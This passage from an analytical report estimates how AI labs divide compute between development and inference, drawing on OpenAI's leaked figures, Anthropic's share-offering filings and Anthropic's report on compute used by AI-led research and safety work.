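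Distillation saves the most compute, but its savings are limited too. Developers used outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to train smaller models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the original scored 71.5%, a smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 34%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably by less than ten. A lab that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

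Epoch AI also points out that leading labs can copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their models. This matters for who wins the race, but a follower could still save a lot by copying. Although followers spend a large amount on experiments, they might have had to spend several times more without borrowed ideas.

Both companies' research and development expenses rose in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's rose 139% to $297 million, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026). Z.ai's rose 34% to 2.13 billion yuan, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). These totals include salaries and final training runs, so they don't show whether spending on experiments grew at the same rate.

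How much copying saves affects how far experiment compute limits progress. If it saves a lot, the expensive part of research is finding out which ideas work, and a lab that already knows can skip most of the experiments. But it knows only because another lab ran them. A lab at the frontier has nobody to copy, so it and its automated researchers could make similar savings only by predicting the results of experiments without running them.

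If copying saves little, the constraint is tighter. Labs would need experiments even for ideas they know to be good, to make them work with their own data, code and chips. Better judgement about which ideas to pursue would not remove that work. The large share of spending outside final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai is slight evidence for this view. So is Olmo 3, whose developers could draw on a large open literature and still used 82% of their GPU-hours before the final runs. The two Chinese companies' low absolute spending is probably stronger evidence against it, since a 20-fold gap is too large for the accounting errors to explain.

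## OpenAI in 2025 and 2026: how the budget grew

OpenAI's compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and in May 2026 the company expected to spend about $50 billion that year. Development spending rose each year. Spending on customer inference grew faster in 2025 and reached about half the total, but OpenAI forecast that most of the increase in 2026 would go to development.

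OpenAI has not published accounts, so the figures differ a good deal in quality:

| Period | Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Development compute, forecast during the year | about $9bn | Estimate from leaked projections |
| 2025 | Development compute | $8.3bn | Estimate from press reports |
| 2025 | All compute | $16.3bn | Leaked |
| 2025 | All operating costs | $34.0bn | Audited, then leaked |
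| 2025 | Research and development expenses | $19.2bn | Audited, then leaked |
| 2026 | Model training | $32bn | Leaked projection, early 2026 |
| 2026 | All compute | about $50bn | Projection given in court, May 2026 |
| 2026 | Cash burn | $45bn | Leaked projection, December 2026 |
| 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure | $856bn | Leaked projection, July 2026 |

### Why research expenses are not compute

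The $19.2 billion for research and development comes from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives matching totals from the Financial Times. Development compute was probably about half of the $19.2 billion. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, September 2025) put it at about $9 billion for the year, based on leaked projections. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) later gave $8.3 billion.

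Most of the difference is staff pay. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the whole research budget at about $15 billion: $8.3 billion for AI compute, $0.6 billion for networking and other computing costs, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, and $0.4 billion for offices and administration. The staff figure is a guess. The article assumed that 60% of compute went to research and applied the same share to pay, but its revised figures now put research's share of compute nearer to half.

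Much of this pay was in stock, of which OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in 2025. Stock awards use no cash or chips, but their value counts as an expense in the accounts. A company's research expenses can therefore jump when its shares become more valuable, even if it runs the same experiments. Stock awards are probably also part of why OpenAI's expenses exceeded its forecasts. Documents that investors saw in the summer of 2025 projected spending of $22 billion for the year, according to Fortune (2025), and the audited total was $12 billion higher. If the projection left out stock awards, as OpenAI's 2024 projection did, they account for half of the gap.

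Audited research expenses are still $4 billion above the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. They include $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which is $2.3 billion more than Sevilla and colleagues estimated for all development compute. The other $8.6 billion covered pay, data, offices and any research compute from other cloud companies. Development compute could therefore have been anywhere from 43% of research expenses, if the $8.3 billion estimate is right, to about 69%, if all the Microsoft payments were for development and other cloud companies supplied another $2.6 billion of compute.

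### Plans for 2026 and the cash burn

OpenAI's spending forecasts for 2026 have risen repeatedly. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the company expected to spend $32 billion on training that year, more than three times an older projection. OpenAI expected to spend about $65 billion on training in 2027. Through 2030, it expected training to account for nearly $440 billion, or two thirds, of the $665 billion it would spend on training and running models. In May, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that total computing costs for 2026 would be $50 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

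The long-range forecasts have grown even faster. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an expected computing bill of more than $150 billion for 2025 to 2030. In a presentation prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal, OpenAI put the figure for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. Stan (2026) compares this with the $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February, but warns that the July figure covers "infrastructure" as well as compute. Part of the increase may therefore come from a change of definition.

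Cash burn is a poor guide to the compute budget. It measures how much more cash goes out than comes in, so it also depends on sales, on when bills fall due and on who finances the data centres. In the July presentation, the compute bill was larger than February's target, yet projected burn through 2030 had fallen from $305 billion in May to $278 billion because partners were paying for much of the construction.

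The latest reports, however, point to much higher spending. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 burn about 80% above the February forecast of $25 billion, and expects another $40 billion in 2027. Spending accelerated after the first quarter, when OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the same report. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, including share awards, on revenue of about $10 billion. Its costs in that quarter were therefore more than two thirds of those for all of 2025.

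OpenAI's revenue plus its cash burn roughly equals the cash it pays out. In February it expected revenue of $30 billion and a burn of $25 billion, which implies outlays of about $55 billion. By December, revenue was $35 billion and the burn was $45 billion, for a total of $80 billion. Two main causes of the burn were large computing contracts and the development of hardware, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the extra $25 billion went to compute.

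### Development and inference, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between development and inference in 2025, after giving development a larger share in 2024. Two methods support the even split. Subtracting $8.3 billion of development compute from the $16.3 billion total leaves $8.0 billion for inference, which puts development's share at 51%. Sevilla and colleagues instead started from revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, which imply that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on running its models and that development's share was 49%.

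Other leaks lead to very different estimates. If all $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft bought development compute, development took 65% of the $16.3 billion. But extending Zitron's nine months of Azure figures to the full year at the same rate gives $11.6 billion for inference, which leaves 29% for development.

The treatment of free users could explain part of the conflict. Serving paying users reportedly cost about $4.5 billion, and serving free users nearly as much, but the audited cost of revenue was only $7.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If the cost of revenue includes that payment of some $2.6 billion, the remaining $4.9 billion would cover the paying users but few of the free ones. Most of the cost of free users would then have to be recorded elsewhere. Marketing could include only part of it, because OpenAI's marketing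 payments to Microsoft were $527 million. Some may therefore be in the research line, which would help explain why that line contains $2.3 billion more than the estimated development compute. If so, the roughly even split still holds, and the 65% is too high.

The 2024 starting point is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development and $1.8 billion on inference, which makes development 74% of the total. However, Sevilla and colleagues say that development compute grew by a factor of about 2.3 in 2025, which implies only $3.6 billion in 2024. They also cite a later report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting. With those two figures, development's share is 60%.

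If OpenAI spent $32 billion of a $50 billion compute budget on training in 2026, development's share would be 64%. That plan assumed that running models would become much cheaper relative to revenue, with gross margins of at least 52%. If the margin stays at 33%, serving customers costs $23.5 billion on revenue of $35 billion, and development's share of the same budget drops to 53%. The table's low and high figures for 2026 assume that the entire extra $25 billion of cash went on compute, either all for customers or all for development.

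| | Low | Most plausible | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development share, 2024 | 44% | 60% to 74% | 77% |
| Development share, 2025 | 29% | about 50% | 65% |
| Development share, 2026 | 43% | 50% to 65% | 76% |

The fall in development's share in 2025 is more certain than its size. The cost of running models quadrupled that year, according to The Decoder, while the estimates for development compute imply that it grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3. The rise in 2026 is much less certain, because it is based on a spending plan that OpenAI has since exceeded. Revenue was only $5 billion above the February forecast, so most of the extra spending probably did not go to serving customers, but some of it may have paid for hardware or for capacity that OpenAI will use later.

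In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's models exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Those prices also raised inference's share of spending relative to its share of chips. The 2025 shift therefore doesn't show that experiments had become less valuable.

OpenAI's development compute grew much more than its spending on that compute. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. Epoch AI converts this to a rise from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. That is enough to supply some 8 to 9 billion H100-hours over the year, more than four times the 2024 amount. If development's share fell from three quarters to half, and both uses ran on a similar mix of chips, development compute still tripled. Spending on it rose by only about two thirds because newer chips do more computation per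 dollar.

### GPT-5's smaller final run

While this budget was growing, OpenAI released a flagship model, GPT-5, that probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. The older model, released in February 2025, came from a very large pretraining run. Epoch AI thinks the final training run for GPT-5, released that August, was smaller, which would be a first for the GPT series.

The reason is a change in the stages after pretraining. Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all of post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a lab match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of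 pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs about as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind, so the final run costs $22 million instead of $202 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and obtained something better still. Epoch AI gives several reasons why it did not. Testing a post-training method takes more time and compute on a larger model, because the model has to run through practice problems. There was also not yet enough of the high-quality practice material that the methods needed. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI doubts that this was the deciding factor.

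Development spending nevertheless rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even with the longest plausible amortisation period, the 2024 figure would be only $7 billion. These totals cover all of OpenAI, which was also working on video models and GPT-5's successors, so they cannot prove that GPT-5 itself took more development compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks it probably did.

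A rough comparison suggests that GPT-5's final training run was a small part of OpenAI's spending on development compute before the release. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about 35% of OpenAI's research spending for 2025 fell in the four months before GPT-5's release. The same share of development compute spending is $2.9 billion. The final run probably cost less than the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, $390 million, which is 13% of the $2.9 billion.

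The final run is therefore a poor measure of a lab's effort. It measures the compute needed to carry out a training recipe, and a recipe can need less compute precisely because the lab has spent more on improving it. OpenAI's compute bill more than doubled in 2025, but anyone who looked only at the size of its flagship runs would have concluded that the company was scaling back. The size of a run also depends partly on how it is defined. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the large model's own training should count towards the small one's total.

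In GPT-5, a discovery about post-training replaced a great deal of pretraining compute, so better algorithms can substitute for chips. But if Epoch AI is right, other limits kept OpenAI from exploiting the discovery fully, because it lacked the time, data and experiment compute to make it work at a larger scale. Epoch AI inferred this from the timing and the market, and OpenAI has not documented it.

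### GPT-6 Astra reversed the decline

Epoch AI predicted that the saving would be temporary. By one estimate, labs could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and any further scaling would increase the total compute budget.

The prediction for GPT-6 appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes the model's training run as the largest in the company's history, with pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), from the gaming site 3DM, reports Brockman as saying that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems.

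A GB200 Blackwell GPU has, on paper, about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 100,000 of them equal roughly 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would make the new cluster 2.5 to 6 times as powerful as the one used for GPT-4.5. The length of the GPT-6 run isn't public. If it lasted 122 days, the midpoint of the estimated range for GPT-4.5, and computing cost $2 per H100-hour, the run cost about $1.5 billion.

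That is nearly four times the midpoint cost of GPT-4.5, but under 5% of the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. The same cluster would have had to run for almost two years to use a quarter of that budget. The share spent on all final runs that year is higher than 5%, because it also includes other models and GPT-6's post-training. Even so, the larger final run leaves most of the development budget unexplained, as in 2024. Some of the remainder now pays for agents that OpenAI's researchers use, if the company counts the agents' compute as training.

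### How much faster than the world can labs grow?

OpenAI could expand this quickly partly because most of the world's AI chips were used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI together probably used less than half. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, open models and scientific or image-generating systems, among other things.

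The estimate depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were working by then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's more recent estimates for the five labs, published in September 2026, total 6.1 million. That is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so the five labs' share is likely, but not certain, to be a minority.

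A lab that grows faster than the world's supply takes a larger share of it every year:

share after *t* years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^*t*

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In one Epoch AI scenario, their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The world's compute may well grow more slowly, since Epoch AI thinks current investment trends would support anything from doubling to tripling each year. If it grows 2.5 times a year, the two companies reach 80% in three years, and if it doubles, they reach it in two.

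In practice, the limit would constrain them earlier. Long-term contracts cover much of the existing capacity, and by May 2026 GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% that year, an increase Epoch AI attributes mostly to these two companies. They can also use rivals' chips, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

Once the spare share is gone, a lab's compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy. Progress could continue even with constant investment, which would still add chips for years, and the chips keep improving. But a lab that wanted to expand its experiments faster than the world's chip supply grew would have to take compute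 from its customers or competitors.

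## Anthropic's share-offering documents: total compute and internal use of Claude

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and almost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the documents it filed in preparation for selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Auditors have examined the annual accounts for 2025 but not the results for 2026, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still carries a warning that the information is incomplete and may change.

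### The compute bill, quarter by quarter

The table uses figures from the filing as reported by three sources: *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra; EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026); and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Some of the quarterly amounts come from subtracting one period's figure from another's, or from dividing revenue by the published ratio of revenue to compute.

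| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | $2.01 |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $1.48 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04bn | about $3.0bn | $1.45 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.4bn | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.6bn | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $0.58 |

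Anthropic spent $2.01 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than compute expense. In the first half of 2026, compute expense was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high.

Anthropic could hardly have added chips fast enough to match that growth in sales. It typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of what it used in mid-2026 when its revenue was a small fraction of what it later became. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline's leases, where payments start when the aircraft arrive, whether or not the seats are filled. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was evidently using all the capacity it had.

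In the third quarter, compute expense rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. The main reason was $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute expense, bought at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. Spending therefore grew faster than the amount of computation. For example, if short-term capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the previous quarter, the amount of computation rose by about 47%, about as much as revenue.

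Later figures will be harder to compare with these because Anthropic is changing how it obtains chips. Until recently, it mostly bought computing as a service from companies such as Amazon and Google, and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like an investment in equipment, with costs spread over time.

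### How much was left for development?

Anthropic groups its costs by what it bought, with one line for compute and infrastructure and another for personnel. The compute line combines customer inference with development, and analysts who have examined the filing give no separate amount for either. Sacra warns that compute spending covers more than serving customers, so comparing it with revenue does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic does not report how many tokens it processed for customers or the cost per token, which outsiders could have used to estimate the cost of customer inference.

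The totals do set a limit, however. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion and compute expense was $8.945 billion. Even if all that compute had served customers, $7.341 billion would have remained, which is 45% of revenue. Anthropic certainly used some compute for development, so its margin after paying for customer inference must have been higher than 45%. For any assumed margin, the remainder is:

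compute left for development = total compute − (1 − margin) × revenue

At a margin of 60%, serving customers took 40% of revenue, or $6.5 billion, which left $2.4 billion for development. Each additional percentage point of margin shifts $163 million from serving customers to development. The next table repeats the calculation for other margins and for single quarters.

| Assumed margin | Left, first half of 2026 | Share of first-half compute | Left, first quarter | Left, second quarter | Left, third quarter |
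|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.8bn | 9% | $1.0bn | less than zero | $1.4bn |
| 60% | $2.4bn | 27% | $1.5bn | $0.9bn | $3.1bn |
| 70% | $4.1bn | 45% | $2.0bn | $2.1bn | $4.8bn |
| 85% | $6.5bn | 73% | $2.7bn | $3.8bn | $7.3bn |

The quarterly figures narrow the range. The margin in the second quarter was at least 52%, because Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its compute, and at a 50% margin serving customers alone would have cost $5.8 billion. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the filing, inferred a gross margin of about 44%, apparently by counting all compute as a cost of serving customers. That method gives the lowest margin the figures allow and poorly estimates the actual margin.

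A steady margin of 60% is possible, but development compute would then have followed an odd path, falling from $1.5 billion in the first quarter to $0.9 billion in the second and then more than tripling. A steady margin would have to be at least 68% for development compute not to fall in the second quarter. The margin may have been that high, or it may have risen in the second quarter as customers filled idle capacity. But development compute may really have fallen. Quarterly revenue grew by $6.8 billion on chips that Anthropic had mostly ordered long before, and the quickest way to meet the demand would have been to move some of them from research to serving customers.

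The headline of Palazzolo's newsletter in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher margin. If 85% of all revenue is left after paying for the compute that serves every user, development took almost three quarters of first-half compute. But companies define margins differently, and using one that leaves out the compute for free users, or covers only one kind of sale, would overstate development's share.

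The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- "Serving customers" covers free users as well as paying ones, since Anthropic pays for both out of the same line.
- The remainder is not all development. It includes idle capacity, any infrastructure other than chips, and employees' own use of Claude, some of which has nothing to do with research.
- All the compute that customers used is in the compute line. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies bear some of the cost of running Claude and keep part of the price in return, serving customers took less of the compute line than the table assumes.
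- The shares are shares of spending. If Anthropic bought the expensive short-term capacity mainly for customers, development's share of the chips in the third quarter was larger than its share of the bill.

### Two tests of leaked figures

Leaks offer a split between training and inference for 2025. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous set of estimates from before the filing, puts that year's training spending at $4.1 billion, and leaked figures also imply about $2.7 billion for inference. Training would be about 60% of the combined $6.8 billion.

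The filing provides a check on the total. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025. Its fourth-quarter revenue, the difference between the full-year and nine-month figures, was $2.04 billion. Tully gives the ratio of revenue to compute for that quarter as 0.69, but also writes that Anthropic took in 67 cents per dollar of infrastructure cost. A ratio of 0.69 implies fourth-quarter compute expense of $2.96 billion, and 0.67 implies $3.04 billion. Adding the nine-month spending gives a full-year total of $7.3 to $7.4 billion.

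The leaked total is therefore about 8% too low, which is close for figures from an unnamed source. Anthropic's line for compute and infrastructure may also include items that the leaks left out. The match supports the leaked total more than the split between training and inference, because an overestimate of training could have cancelled an underestimate of inference. If the leaked amounts are otherwise sound and the missing half billion or so belongs entirely to one of them, development took between 56% and 63% of compute in 2025. OpenAI's share that year was probably about half.

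The leaked split also suggests a lower bound for 2026. At the 2025 rate, Anthropic would spend $2.05 billion on development compute in half a year. If it spent at least that much in the first half of 2026, its margin was at least 58% and development took at least 23% of its compute. The upper end of the range is still 73%, which assumes an 85% margin.

Investors saw another set of figures during a fundraising round in the spring of 2026. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents of every revenue dollar on compute in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second. The filing's figures give 72 cents for the first quarter, a difference that rounding could explain, but 48 cents for the second. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, compared with the $559 million it had expected.

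The leaked figures were accurate for the finished quarter but well off for the quarter in progress, even though the company itself made the forecast. This is a reason to trust leaked results more than leaked projections. The leaked OpenAI figures for 2024 included both results and projections.

### Internal use grew more than 250 times

Anthropic also disclosed how much its own staff use Claude. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports from the filing that the value of this use at list prices grew more than 250 times between January and September 2026. In April, the monthly value passed the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock pay, for the first time.

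List-price value is what an outside customer would pay for the tokens that staff and their agents use. Anthropic applies a fixed price schedule, so its price cuts during the year did not reduce the growth figure, but a switch to more expensive models would have increased it. Sacra lists the price of a million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. An employee who switched from Opus to Fable and used the same number of tokens would therefore add two and a half times as much to the total.

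Anthropic's payroll gives some idea of the amounts involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts personnel expenses for the first half of 2026 at $3.152 billion, an average of $525 million a month. If that total includes stock, as such totals usually do, the payroll amount that internal use of Claude passed in April was lower than this average.

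Growth of 250 times in eight months means doubling every month. If monthly pay without stock was $300 million and growth was even, the value of internal use would have risen from $38 million in January to $300 million in April and about $9.5 billion in September. By comparison, Anthropic's entire compute bill, including compute for customers, averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter.

Growth was probably less steady than that. If most of it came by April or soon after, the September value could have been a small fraction of $9.5 billion. The disclosure gives a growth factor and one crossing point, which fit a wide range of September values.

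*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers, measured internal use in hours, without relying on prices. It found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the agents worked as many hours as about 32,000 people would. Hours are a poor guide to compute, since one agent can use many times more tokens in an hour than another, but they confirm that agents were doing a large amount of work, however it is priced.

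Much of that work was outside research. Wilmers and colleagues also found that sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts as agents spread. The 250-fold growth covers the whole company, so it doesn't measure growth in AI research labour. Anthropic addresses research labour in a separate publication, which counts how much development compute AI-led research uses.

People can also use only so much of this output. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and staff have begun building tools to keep track of it. Some of the tokens behind the 250-fold growth therefore probably went to work that nobody read closely, or to agents checking other agents, so a lab's use of AI labour can grow much faster than its useful results.

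### Why the list price overstates the cost

List prices include Anthropic's margin, so internal use costs Anthropic less than its value at those prices. If internal use costs about as much to serve as customer use, a dollar of it at list prices costs Anthropic roughly 40 cents at a margin of 60%, 30 cents at 70%, and 15 cents at 85%. When the list-price value of internal use matched cash pay in April, its cost to Anthropic would therefore have been 15% to 40% of that pay.

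Even this may be too high, because many customers pay less than the list price. Anthropic charges less for input that a model has already processed and for jobs that can wait. Internal agents that reread the same code all day would qualify for the first discount, and overnight research jobs for the second. If Anthropic ignores these discounts when it values its own use, each dollar of list-price value represents less computation than a typical dollar of revenue. Agents running on otherwise idle capacity also add almost nothing to Anthropic's computing costs.

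The opposite can happen when chips are scarce. In the third quarter Anthropic was buying short-term capacity at high prices, so any internal job that forced it to buy more cost much more than the average. If a job took chips that could have served a paying customer, Anthropic also gave up the revenue from that customer, though its accounts would show only the cost of the chips. In such a quarter, the list price may be a reasonable guide for a manager deciding whether to run one more agent.

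Neely also points out that a company can cut its use of AI in an afternoon, unlike its wages. Internal use is therefore a flexible part of the compute budget. Anthropic could give the chips it uses internally to customers during a surge in demand and take them back later, while a large training run is harder to interrupt and an employee takes months to hire. This makes one month's internal use weak evidence of what the company plans to spend on it over a year.

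### AI building AI as a business plan

According to Neely's summary of the filing, Anthropic tells investors that internal use of Claude compounds the pace of its development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes "closing the loop", meaning AI systems that improve their successors, as the company's core business plan. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

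Misleading investors carries much less legal risk in a statement of strategy than in a figure in the accounts. Investors who expect AI to speed up its own development may also pay more for the shares. The plan is good evidence that Anthropic wants to spend compute on internal agents even when customers would pay for the same chips, but it doesn't show that AI is already speeding up its own development. The growth in internal use doesn't show this either, because it measures how much work Anthropic gave to Claude, not how much that work improved the next model.

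Anthropic also expects to need more chips. Sacra reports that its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is more than three times the roughly $21.8 billion it spent on compute in the previous twelve months. According to Tully, the company cannot cancel 70% by value of its seven largest infrastructure deals. Much of the new capacity will serve customers, so one cannot infer from the commitments how much Anthropic values additional experiments. But if Anthropic's progress accelerates over the next year, its compute will also be increasing greatly, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms alone.

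## Anthropic's count of compute used by AI-led research

Anthropic's share-offering documents combine research and customer inference in one line. On 17 September 2026, a few weeks before filing them, the company published a report with some figures on its development compute alone. The report proposes three measurements that any leading lab could publish: how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. It offers them as a way to monitor a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for only days before. The company included compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

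The compute figures cover 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D. The report also gives a figure of 12%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures.

### Two readings of the 12%

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of all AI R&D compute. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, instead reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that safety research took 6% of all AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute used for AI-led R&D. 박정환 (2026) gives the same breakdown as IT之家 in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

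The safety reading is probably correct. Both accounts that support it appeared the day after the report and describe the report's methods in detail, while EconoTimes published a short item five weeks later. If those accounts are right, the 12% doesn't measure how much compute AI-led research uses.

It does set an upper limit, however. Safety research within AI-led work cannot use more compute than all safety research together:

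AI-led share × 12% ≤ 6%, so AI-led share ≤ 50%

Both percentages are approximate, and rounding could raise the limit to about 57%. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic defined safety research the same way for both. The table shows what different AI-led shares would imply about the rest of development.

| AI-led share of development compute | Safety's share of the other development compute |
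|---|---|
| 12% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 33% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

If the share had been 50%, Anthropic's researchers would have used no compute for safety work they led themselves, which is hard to believe. The true share was therefore probably well below half, though the figures don't set a lower limit.

On this reading, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-led work as in development overall, possibly because people still directed the largest training runs. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so leaving the largest runs out of the total would raise safety's share.

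Anthropic calls its safety figures conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the separate compute used for classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports a figure for final training runs or for experiments led by people, so the disclosure cannot replace the estimates of final runs made for OpenAI and the Chinese labs.

### As a share of all compute

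Anthropic's percentages are shares of development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Multiplying them by development's share of all compute gives shares of the total. If development took half of Anthropic's compute, for example, 12% of development compute was 6% of the total. The accounts for the first half of 2026 are consistent with a development share from about 23% to 73%, so the table uses three values.

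| | Development takes 30% | Development takes 50% | Development takes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, at 6% of development | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| AI-led research, if it took 12% of development | 3.6% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| AI-led research, at its upper limit of 50% | 15% | 25% | 35% |

Anthropic's compute expense averaged about $750 million a week in the third quarter. If half of that went to development, AI-led research would have cost about $45 million in the July week under EconoTimes' reading, and at most about $190 million under the other reading.

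Even with EconoTimes' reading, then, uncertainty about the development share more than doubles the range. Uncertainty about what the 12% refers to matters more.

### Agents' own inference, or the experiments they launch?

Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 defines AI-led compute. Anthropic could have counted the agents' own inference, the experiments they launch, or both. An experiment often uses far more compute than the agent that launched it.

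The AI-led share of compute depends on how the lab defines it. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of development compute. Agents on AI-led projects use 5 units to think and write code, the experiments they launch use 20, and everything else uses 75. The AI-led share is 5% if the lab counts only the agents' inference, 20% if it counts only their experiments, and 25% if it counts both.

Each definition would also give a 12% share a different meaning for the dispute over a compute bottleneck:

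- **Inference only.** Anthropic would be spending about $1 on running agents in AI-led projects for every $7 on the rest of development, most of it presumably experiments and training. That would fit the view that abundant labour has not replaced experiments. A rising share would be a sign that labour was starting to replace them.
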